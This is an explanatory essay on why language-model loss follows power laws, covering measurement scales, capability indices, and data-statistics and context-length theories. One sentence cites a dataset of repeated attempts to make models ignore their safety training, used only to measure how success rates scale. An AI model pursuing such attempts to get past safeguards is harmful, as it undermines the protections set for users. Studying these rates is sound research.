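The only solution valid for every m is L = a/D, a power law with exponent −1. This derivation is of the same kind as Taylor's, but it predicts the wrong exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured −0.095, and the Chinchilla fit gives −0.28 for the part of the loss that depends on data. The list of variables must therefore be incomplete.

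One candidate for the missing variable is the distance, in tokens, over which words in a text influence one another. This distance, D_0, also shrinks by a factor of m when tokens become m times longer. Including D_0 changes the law to L = F(D/D_0)/D_0, where F can be any function. The exponent would then have to come from a theory of text or from a fit, as in incomplete similarity.

Changing the tokenizer is not exactly a change of unit, because tokens vary in length and a larger vocabulary adds parameters to the model. Measuring the loss in bits per byte of text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, removes the dependence on token length, but the models themselves still differ.

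### Luce's theorem and Rozeboom's objection

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce tried to derive the form of psychological laws from the scales on which researchers measure their variables. He worked on psychophysics, which relates the intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to the strength of the sensation. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary, so the only permitted change is to multiply by a constant. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the zero is also arbitrary, so one may add a constant too. Luce's principle was that if y depends on x, a permitted change in x should produce only a permitted change in y. Only a few forms of continuous function satisfy this principle.

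| Scale of x | Scale of y | Possible laws |
|---|---|---|
| ratio | ratio | a·x^c |
| ratio | interval | a + b·ln x, or a + b·x^c |
| interval | ratio | only a constant |
| interval | interval | a + b·x |

The first row follows from the scale-invariance proof, with freedom to choose units as the premise. In the third row, the function would have to be an exponential to allow for shifting x and a power law to allow for multiplying x, and only a constant function meets both conditions.

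Compute and a language model's loss both have a true zero. The loss is zero when the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1. Applied to language models, Luce's principle would therefore imply that the loss is a power of compute, and no one would need to train a model to show it.

William Rozeboom objected in 1962 that a law can contain constants that have units of their own. Radioactive decay illustrates the problem. The amount of a radioactive substance after time t is

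M = M_0·e^(−t/τ)

Mass and time both have ratio scales, but the decay law relating them is exponential. Switching from seconds to minutes divides both t and the decay constant τ by 60, so their ratio and M stay the same. In his reply, Luce accepted that his principle does not cover laws with constants like τ, which change with the unit. The theorem remains valid for laws without such constants.

With that restriction, however, the choice of units is no longer enough to derive a power law. Applying the theorem requires knowing that no constant like τ sets a special size for x, which is close to assuming scale invariance. The Chinchilla formula doesn't meet this condition because its irreducible loss creates a characteristic model size. The reducible loss could meet it, but someone would have to show that no such constant affects that loss, which can't be done from the units of measurement.

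### Which scale does capability have?

Luce's theorem also requires knowing what type of scale y is measured on, which is unclear for capability. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argued that measuring an attribute requires two separate tasks, showing that the attribute is quantitative and finding a procedure for estimating its size. He thought psychologists had adopted a definition of measurement that drew attention away from the first task.

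If capability can only be ranked, its scale is ordinal, and any change that preserves the ranking is allowed, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms. A power law with a positive exponent, a logarithm and an exponential would then all express the same finding, that more compute makes a system more capable. The choice among them would depend on how someone had assigned numbers to the ranks.

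Narens and Luce (1986) found that, beyond ranking, only three types of scale on the real numbers allow many transformations but not too many: the ratio scale, the interval scale and one type in between. A claim that capability follows a power law, rather than some other rising curve, needs a reason to put capability on one of these scales.

Chess ratings come closest to providing such a reason. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a playing strength, plus a constant. In the underlying model, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If a program gains 60 Elo points with every doubling of compute, its strength grows by a factor of 10^(60/400), or about 1.41, per doubling, so strength is a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.5. The table shows how the program fares against a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start, ignoring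 draws.

| Compute | Elo advantage | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 120 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 16 | 240 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 64 | 360 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 256 | 480 | 15.8 | 94% |

The same games thus give a logarithmic law for the rating, a power law for the odds and an S-shaped curve for the chance of winning. This also settles the question about the chess example in the 2010 essay, because a constant gain in Elo is a constant percentage gain in winning odds. The ratio scale can be tested against tournament results. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 4 to 1.

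A 2026 essay on an internet discussion forum accepts that playing strength can have a ratio scale but doubts that this result carries over to ability in general. Being good at a game and winning it are nearly the same thing, although strong chess engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournaments use unbalanced openings to separate them. Outside games, a model with 1,000 to 1 odds of outscoring another on a coding test is not necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

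The essay makes a similar point about benchmark scores. When a score doubles from 10% to 20%, the ability behind it has not necessarily doubled. Scores of 0% and 100% rarely mean complete inability and complete mastery. A score also has to rise more slowly as it nears 100%, even if the ability keeps improving as fast as before.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

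score = σ(α·(C − D))

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If α is 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% as two. The essay argues that these intervals come from the choice of σ, and that other curves can fit benchmark results just as well. The zero and the unit are conventions too. Epoch first rated GPT-5, an OpenAI model, at 2.7 and later at 150.

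Even with σ fixed, one can replace C with e^C and D with e^D and rewrite the formula so that every predicted score stays the same. Benchmark results therefore can't distinguish the two versions. But if a model gains one unit of C per tenfold increase in compute, its e^C follows a power law in compute.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This scale has a true zero, and its ratios are meaningful as ratios of working time. The fitted curve, however, has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. A steady rise in log horizon is an exponential rise in the horizon. According to the essay, the two graphs are essentially the same picture on different vertical axes.

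If the time horizon is a direct measure of capability, some steps are hard to believe. The essay cites horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, which would mean that a single update added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined. The step is smaller on the 80% horizon, at about 40% of all earlier progress. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so the logarithm of the horizon might be closer to ability. It also considers the opposite view, that time is the right measure because employers pay for labor by the hour, but finds only a loose connection between time horizons and economic usefulness.

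Another 2026 forum essay defends the logarithm of compute as the natural scale of intelligence on grounds of simplicity. The chance of completing a given task follows a symmetrical S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but a lopsided one when plotted against compute itself. One commenter replied that the curves get their shape from benchmark design, since nobody releases a test that existing models have already mastered. There is also a circularity problem, because a scale chosen to make capability linear in the logarithm of compute can't be evidence that capability follows a logarithmic law.

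Psychophysics still had a similar problem after decades of experiments. People's judgments of the ratio between two sensations fit power laws, and their judgments of differences usually do too, but with smaller exponents. Early thermometers with different liquids also disagreed slightly, but thermodynamics later provided a temperature scale that did not depend on any liquid. Capability does not yet have a theory of that kind.

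### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss avoids part of this problem. It has a true zero and a definite unit, and it is defined without comparing models. But it is an average over all the tokens in a text, while success on a task may depend on a few of them. Turning a law for loss into a law for benchmark scores requires a second law that relates loss to scores.

That second law can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a model's loss on the tokens of an answer starts at 0.5 nats and halves with every 16-fold increase in compute, a power law with an exponent of −0.25. The typical probability of getting a token right is e^(−0.5), or 61%, at the start and 97% after four such increases. If a correct answer needs ten tokens in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.7% to 8%, 29%, 54% and 73%. The loss follows the same power law throughout, yet on a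 test that accepts only perfect answers, the model goes from failing almost every question to getting most of them right.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues used this argument in 2023 to explain reports of "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. They argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same outputs improved smoothly when scored with partial credit. In this example, taking the negative logarithm of the success rate recovers the power law, but only because each step of the calculation is known, including the number of tokens and the independence of the errors.

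The connection is looser on multiple-choice tests because, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in later work, the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 20%, the loss on it falls by 0.69 nats. But if the probability of one wrong option rises from 5% to 25% at the same time, the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. A law for the loss on the right option does not predict the probabilities of the other options.

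Researchers can still fit the relationship between compute and scores directly. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes with similar training) on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. They interpreted these three sums as measures of general, reasoning and programming capability.

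Within each family they examined, the general measure rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope differed between families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 units for Meta's Llama 2 models but only 0.13 for Meta's earlier OPT models. Ruan and colleagues therefore treat the slope as a family's efficiency in turning compute into capability, and fit it separately for each family.

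They then predicted performance on harder tasks with an S-shaped curve:

error = σ(β·S + α)

where S stands for the capability measures, β for their weights and α for a constant. With this formula they predicted how supposedly emergent abilities would develop in larger models from the results of smaller ones. They also predicted the performance of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on tasks that require a series of actions, using only weaker models.

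If, as in the two fits, S is linear in the logarithm of compute and the error rate is a logistic function of S, then the odds of an error (the error rate divided by the success rate) follow a power law in compute, though the error rate itself does not. Converting Elo ratings to winning odds involves the same change of axis. The power law's exponent is the product of two fitted slopes, one of which depends on the model family.

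The straight line also cannot continue forever, because S is a weighted sum of benchmark scores and each score has a maximum of 100%. With the weights Ruan and colleagues report, the general measure can rise by at most about 2.6 units as all scores go from zero to their maximum. A model family with Llama 2's slope would cover that range in five tenfold increases of compute. A logarithmic law for this measure must therefore break down within fewer than the eight orders of magnitude over which Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law for loss.

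## Can the power law in loss be derived from the statistics of the data?

A language model can learn a fact or a rule only if its training text contains examples, and most facts and rules come up rarely. Word frequencies show a similar pattern. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the 10th most common word occurs about ten times as often as the 100th. Some theories derive a power law in the loss from Zipf's law or another power law in the data. They can also predict the loss exponent, because researchers can measure the data's exponent separately.

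### The tail of a Zipf distribution

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that only memorizes. It sees labelled items one at a time and makes an error only on an item it has never seen. If item k makes up a share p_k of the data, the chance that it is missing from n examples is (1 − p_k)^n, and the expected error is

E(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

Suppose that p_k falls as k^−(1+α). This is slightly steeper than 1/k, because otherwise the frequencies of infinitely many items would not add up to a finite total. After n examples, the learner has probably met the items with frequencies well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The rank m that separates the two groups grows as n^(1/(1+α)). The error is roughly the total frequency of all items beyond m:

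∫_m^∞ k^−(1+α) dk = m^−α/α

Replacing m with n^(1/(1+α)) gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same sum to skills. They proposed that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, which they called quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, it learns the most frequently used ones first, and the k-th is useful for a share p_k of tokens, again proportional to k^−(1+α). If each quantum lowers the loss by Δ on the tokens that use it, a network with the first n quanta has the loss

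L_n = L_∞ + Δ·Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ L_∞ + constant·n^−α

where L_∞ is the irreducible loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is α. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) with the number of tokens D. The data exponent is then α/(1+α), as in Hutter's model.

This derivation is not circular, because other frequencies lead to other curves. In Hutter's model, the error is about e^(−n/m) if there are m equally common items, and about 1/n if frequencies fall exponentially with rank. If the item of rank k has frequency proportional to 1/(k·(ln k)²), the items beyond rank k have a total frequency of about 1/ln k, so the error falls as about 1/ln n, more slowly than any power of n. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025)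 considers data built from layers of nested rules. If all the rules are equally common, the network learns them at about the same dataset size, so the learning curve is S-shaped.

Even in Hutter's model, the power law holds only while new items keep appearing. Hutter calculated the error curve for the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted it reasonably well at moderate n, but at large n the error fell exponentially because a finite text has a rarest word.

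### Testing the quanta

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd number. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. Loss can therefore fall smoothly even when individual skills improve suddenly.

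The theory is harder to test on real language because nobody has a list of a language model's quanta. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. The size of the kth largest group fell roughly as k^−1.24. The theory predicts an exponent of −1.083, because the loss of the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, had a parameter exponent of 0.083 (leaving out the largest model tested, which did not fit the line). Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more and consider the two figures roughly compatible. But the theory could hardly have failed this test, because a slope of 1.24 ± 0.2 allows any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34.

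The theory also predicts a relation between the two exponents, which published fits can test without any grouping of tokens.

| Fit | Parameter exponent α | Predicted data exponent α/(1+α) | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The theory requires the data exponent to be the smaller of the two. Only Hoffmann and colleagues' fit meets this requirement, and in Besiroglu and colleagues' reanalysis of the same experiments, the data exponent is the larger one.

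If each prediction depended on one quantum, the loss on a token would drop at one particular model size. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens like this, but another difficulty for their theory is that on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. They can explain this by assuming that many quanta contribute to one prediction, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also concede that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

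Zipf's law also appears outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds it in the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself.

### Dimension, spectra and clusters

In another theory, the power law comes from the geometry of the data. Suppose a network approximates a function by dividing a D-dimensional space into cells of width ε. It needs about (1/ε)^D cells, so with N cells the width is about N^(−1/D). If the function has a bounded slope, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to that width. A better approximation inside each cell changes the exponent to c/D, where c depends on the type of network. D is the number of directions in which the data vary (the dimension of the "data manifold"), which can be much smaller than the number of input values.

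With c = 4, a typical value for networks made of linear pieces, Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 would require about 53 dimensions, and Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would require about 12. Hutter writes that Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan confirmed the law by estimating the dimension D in the next-to-last layer of trained networks. D then depends partly on the network, so the test is less independent than one based on counting words would be.

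Kernel theories replace the ranked skills with ranked patterns of variation. A kernel method makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between examples, and it learns the patterns with the largest variance first. If the variance of the k-th pattern falls as a power of k, the patterns not yet learned leave a power-law tail, as unlearned quanta do. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyzes a related model with finite data and finitely many parameters. It found a scaling law when the data had a power-law spectrum, but not when the data varied equally and independently in every direction. The scaling law also required the number of hidden variables that generate the data to be much larger than both the dataset and the model, because the loss levels off at the end of the spectrum.

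None of these theories explains why so many kinds of data should have a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes an answer from percolation theory, which studies how randomly connected points form clusters. In Brill's model, the points are possible inputs, and a link joins two neighbours if the same function can handle both. With few links, all clusters are small, and with many links, one cluster dominates. At the threshold between these cases, cluster sizes follow a power law. For data with six or more dimensions, the theory gives the k-th largest cluster a size proportional to k^−2. This corresponds to α = 1 and a data exponent of 1/2, provided the network learns the function on each cluster quickly enough.

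Brill derives both the data's power law and its exponent without fitting either to language. But language models have smaller data exponents, such as 0.28 or 0.37 in the two Chinchilla fits. Brill treats 1/2 as a theoretical optimum and concludes that somewhat more efficient learning remains possible. On that reading, a low measured exponent cannot count against the theory. Nothing in the model pushes the number of links to the threshold, either. Brill suggests that people choose datasets near it, since data with too few links can only be memorized and data with too many are very inefficient to learn. The predictions matched experiments with a nearest-neighbour method on simulated clusters, but Brill did not look for such clusters in real data.

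### From word counts to a bound on the loss

Łukasz Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* sets out the assumptions needed to derive the power law in loss from word frequencies. The argument has three steps, where h is a number between 0 and 1.

1. If frequencies fall as k^(−1/h), a text of t tokens contains about t^h different words, which is Heaps' law. The rate at which new words appear therefore falls as t^−(1−h).
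2. Suppose that each word comes with a fact that nobody can guess before the word first appears and that never changes afterward. New words then bring new information at a rate of at least t^−(1−h), up to a constant. This is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis about the entropy of text.
3. A model trained on t tokens cannot know facts that those tokens do not contain. Its loss on later text must exceed the irreducible loss by at least a constant times t^−(1−h).

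A similar argument, based on how much a model can store, gives a parameter exponent of at most (1−h)/h. With h = 1/(1+α), the limits on the data and parameter exponents are α/(1+α) and α, the same exponents that Michaud and colleagues derived. Dębowski's result is weaker than theirs because it only bounds how fast the loss can fall, but the third step holds for any source of text that satisfies the Hilberg condition and any training method.

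The second step is the most artificial. Dębowski calls this picture of words and facts highly idealized and wants to replace it with a more general condition. The third step concerns the loss on the least favourable stretch of later text rather than on average text. Dębowski also extends the bound to compute by treating compute as a limit on information. He considers this assumption fragile and writes that nobody seems to have derived the power law for compute yet.

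Researchers have estimated h at about 0.8 by compressing large collections of text. The upper limits on the exponents are then 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan's exponents of 0.095 and 0.076 are well below these limits, but Chinchilla's 0.28 and 0.34 exceed them. An h of 0.72 or less would remove the conflict. The bound might also not apply, either because one of its assumptions is false or because the fitted exponents do not describe how loss falls as datasets become very large.

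### How far back a model can look

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós, Surya Ganguli and Matthieu Wyart derived the exponent starting from the distance over which words in a text influence one another, rather than from how often words occur. In their account, more training data helps a model mainly by letting it use words from further back.

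The first input is the correlation between tokens that are n positions apart. For every pair of tokens, one compares how often they occur at that distance with how often they would do so by chance. The differences form a table, and the strength of its strongest pattern (its largest singular value) measures the correlation. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this strength falls roughly as n^−β. With P training tokens, random sampling produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect the real one only while

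n^−β > constant·P^(−1/2)

The longest usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).

The second input is the value of a longer context. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token, meaning the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor that knows the n tokens before it. It falls toward a limit H_∞, and the hypothesis is that H_n − H_∞ is proportional to n^−γ. If a model makes nearly perfect use of the context it can detect and no use of anything further back, its loss is H_n at the longest usable n. Substituting P^(1/(2β)) for n gives

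L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent contains no adjustable constant, but it depends on both inputs being power laws. If correlations instead fell exponentially with distance, the usable context would grow only as ln P, and the reducible loss would fall as a power of ln P.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not estimate the entropies H_n by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Instead, they trained models on as much of the text as possible and used the models' loss at each context length as the estimate. They then trained transformers from scratch on datasets of different sizes and fitted the slope of the resulting loss curves.

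| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, from conditional entropies | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, first 5 points (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted exponent, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted exponent, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

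On TinyStories, ten times the data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss by about 35%. On WikiText, the predicted cut is about 28%. The fitted exponents agree with the predictions, though on TinyStories they drift downward as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this kind of deviation once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read.

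### The scaling collapse

The theory also predicts the loss at each context length separately. Let L_n(P) be the loss of a model that predicts the next token from the previous n tokens, after training on P tokens. These curves differ, because a longer context allows a lower loss but takes more data to exploit. On TinyStories, a context of 16 tokens needs 16^(2β), or about 130 times, as much data as a context of one token, and its loss should be 16^−γ, or about 0.41 times, as high. The theory implies

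L_n(P) = n^−γ·ℓ(P/n^(2β))

with the same function ℓ for every n. If one divides P by n^(2β) and multiplies the loss by n^γ, all the curves should fall onto one.

With the measured values of β and γ, the curves align closely on both datasets. This scaling collapse is a stricter test than matching a single slope, because the same two values have to align a whole family of curves. The alignment gets visibly worse when β moves outside its margin of error, or when γ on TinyStories moves outside 0.31 to 0.34. The collapse does not determine ℓ, just as Kaplan and colleagues' joint scaling of parameters and data left one function undetermined.

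Models built like Meta's LLaMA are an exception. On TinyStories, their curves line up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured 0.88 ± 0.06. Cagnetta and colleagues write that this does not affect their main conclusion, since the slope of the total loss still agrees with 0.185. But with β = 0.65, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25. The two tests therefore give different values of β for this type of model, and the theory does not yet explain why.

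### The premises of the context theory

Both inputs are exponents of power laws fitted to measured points, and some of the fits use few points. On WikiText, γ comes from contexts of one, two and three tokens, because only those losses had settled. The estimate of β uses six distances between 1 and 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different slope. The theory explains the power law in loss using two other power laws, but it does not explain why text has those two.

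The prediction could also be circular, since γ comes from the losses of trained models. But γ describes how the loss depends on context length in models trained on the most data, while the prediction is about how the loss depends on the amount of data. Different architectures also gave consistent entropy curves. These included Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which predicts from counts of matching passages. This supports the claim that γ is a property of the text.

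The formulas describe the loss above the irreducible loss H_∞, but the fits of γ and the final exponent are straight lines through the total loss on log-log plots. The predicted relation between the slopes still holds. If the loss equals H_n at the usable context, its slope in P is the slope of H_n in n divided by 2β, whatever the shape of H_n. But if H_∞ is positive, both fitted values would understate the exponents of the reducible loss, as in other fits that omit the irreducible loss.

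The derivation also assumes that models quickly learn to use whatever context they can detect. If the loss at a fixed context length approaches its limit as P^−δ, the exponent of the total loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that δ was larger than 0.185 in every case. Their values of δ depend on the estimated limit they subtracted from each curve, which they chose to make the remainder as straight as possible on a log-log plot.

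Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and simple counting models. They suggest that deep networks might form a universality class, a set of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can learn artificial data with nested rules from less data than the correlation argument implies they need. The exponent γ/(2β) is therefore not a limit on all possible methods. In other theories, the exponent does not depend on the data.

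Finally, the tests cover a small part of the range in which companies train models. Their usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues note that leading models are trained on well over a trillion tokens and can process contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. They leave open whether the same mechanism dominates at that scale.

### Repeated attempts at a task

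These theories all concern loss or prediction errors. A related argument gives a power law for success on tasks in the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and one success in k attempts is enough. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The average failure rate over many problems can still follow a power law, because the hard problems remain after the easy ones are solved.

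Let ρ(p) be the density of problems with success rate p, and suppose that it behaves as A·p^(b−1) near zero, with b > 0. For large k, only problems with small p contribute much, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ ρ(p)·(1 − p)^k dp ≈ A·∫₀^∞ p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = A·Γ(b)·k^−b

The last step substitutes u = kp. This takes the factor k^−b out of the integral and leaves ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du, which equals Γ(b) and does not depend on k.

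For example, if the density is 0.5·p^(−0.5), then b is 0.5 and the average success rate on one attempt is one third. The average failure rate is 67% after one attempt, 27% after 10, 8.8% after 100 and 2.8% after 1,000. If every problem had a success rate of exactly one third, only 1.7% of problems would remain unsolved after 10 attempts, and practically none after 100.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) found this pattern in data from repeated sampling. In one dataset, Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems. Another consisted of attempts to make models ignore their safety training. The negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly equal to the failure rate when failures are rare, fell exponentially with the number of attempts k on each problem and as a power law on average. The distributions of single-attempt success rates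 also had tails near zero that resembled power laws, as the derivation requires.

Hutter's learning curve has the same mathematical structure, with training examples in place of attempts. An item of frequency p_k remains unseen after n training examples with probability (1 − p_k)^n, and Zipf frequencies give the exponent b = α/(1+α). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this connection to adapt Hutter's model of memorization to repeated attempts.

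For repeated attempts, the converse also holds. A theorem of Karamata's implies that the average failure rate can fall as k^−b only if the share of problems with success rates below p shrinks as p^b for small p, so the premise and the conclusion are equivalent, as scale invariance and power laws are. The derivation is still useful because one can measure each problem's success rate separately. But a success rate of one in a million takes about a million attempts to measure, so checking the premise at p = 1/k requires about as many attempts per problem as checking the power law at k attempts. If the hardest problem has a success rate of one in a million, the average failure rate will eventually fall exponentially. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average failure rate will level off at their share of the total.

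## Can a power law in loss arise without one in the data?

If the power law in loss comes from the training data, a network trained on data without power laws should have a different learning curve. In Hutter's model, for instance, the error falls exponentially when all items are equally common. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data without power laws, and the loss still fitted a power law. A group at MIT goes further and argues that the exponents come from the design of the network and do not depend on the text.

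### Random walks on a random graph

In an Erdős-Rényi graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. Barkeshli and colleagues built one with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, or about 13 neighbors per node. They generated text by a random walk, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbor and treating each visited node as a token. No node is much more common than the others, and correlations between positions fall exponentially with distance. The data therefore don't follow Zipf's law or show the slow decay of correlations found in language.

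Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in a walk, showing them each walk only once. They fitted the loss with a constant plus a power law, and also with a constant plus an exponential, which has the same number of adjustable constants. The power law's average exponents were 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and it fit better in both cases. For parameters, its mean squared error was 1.07 × 10^−8, against 7.03 × 10^−8 for the exponential. For data, its error was 8.86 × 10^−8, and the exponential's was 24 times as large, at 2.13 × 10^−6.

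Barkeshli and colleagues tested only one alternative to the power law, an exponential, which is a sensible choice given Hutter's result. A broken power law, or a power law times a slowly varying factor, might have fitted just as well. The fitted exponents were also sensitive to the range of points included, and the random-graph results depended on a careful search for good learning rates. Barkeshli and colleagues add that an ideal training method for each model size might remove the power law in parameters, because small models often fail to learn a solution they could represent.

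They repeated the experiment with other graphs and with text of increasing complexity, again using two-layer transformers.

| Training data | Power law in the data? | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | no | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | no | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | no | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with power-law numbers of links, 8,192 nodes | yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
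| Word pairs from web text | yes | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | not measured | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | not measured | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | yes | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data exponent barely changed when the number of links per node in the 8,192-node graph was made to follow a power law, but it nearly doubled when the size of the graph changed. The exponents also depend on the training method. With longer contexts, larger batches and a different way of scaling the parameters, the exponents for web text were 0.35 and 0.51.

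### The counting baseline

A power law without one in the data is less surprising than it may seem, because simple counting produces one. Suppose a token has V possible values with probabilities π_a, and one estimates each probability by its share of D observations. The estimate π̂_a is correct on average and has variance π_a(1 − π_a)/D. Its excess loss, meaning the loss above the entropy of the source, is

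Σ π_a·ln(π_a/π̂_a)

Write δ_a = (π̂_a − π_a)/π_a for the relative error. When the errors are small, −ln(1 + δ_a) is close to −δ_a + δ_a²/2. The average of δ_a is zero, and the average of δ_a² is (1 − π_a)/(π_a·D), so the expected excess loss is

Σ π_a·(1 − π_a)/(2·π_a·D) = (V − 1)/(2D)

On a graph, one needs such a table for every node. A node v with d_v neighbors makes up a share p_v of the walk, so its table rests on about p_v·D observations and has an excess loss of (d_v − 1)/(2·p_v·D). Averaging over the walk multiplies this by p_v, which cancels the p_v below the line. With n nodes and E links, the total is

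(2E − n)/(2D) = B/D

For the graph with 8,192 nodes, B is about 49,200. The formula requires enough data for each transition to appear several times, and some smoothing so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero.

The exponent of 1 for counting comes from the variance of an average and would be the same for any fixed table of probabilities. Ten times the data cuts the excess loss by a factor of 10 for counting but by only 5.6 for the transformer, whose exponent is 0.75. Nobody has derived this slower rate. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models may make good solutions easier to reach in a given number of steps, or that power laws may develop inside the network during training.

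*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) gives some support to the second idea. It studies the eigenvalues of matrices in trained networks, which measure the strength of different patterns. The distribution of these eigenvalues often has a power-law tail. In the paper's model, such tails can come from correlations in the data, the training process or the structure of the network. The paper argues that if the data were the only source, different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar power laws, but the measured power laws differ.

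### One third from the softmax

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that today's language models form a universality class, so that changes in data or architecture alter the coefficients of the scaling laws but not the exponents. Their formula is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

where τ is training time, m is the width of the network, ℓ is its number of layers and L_0 is the irreducible loss. Each of the three exponents has its own mechanism, which Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and others had described in earlier papers.

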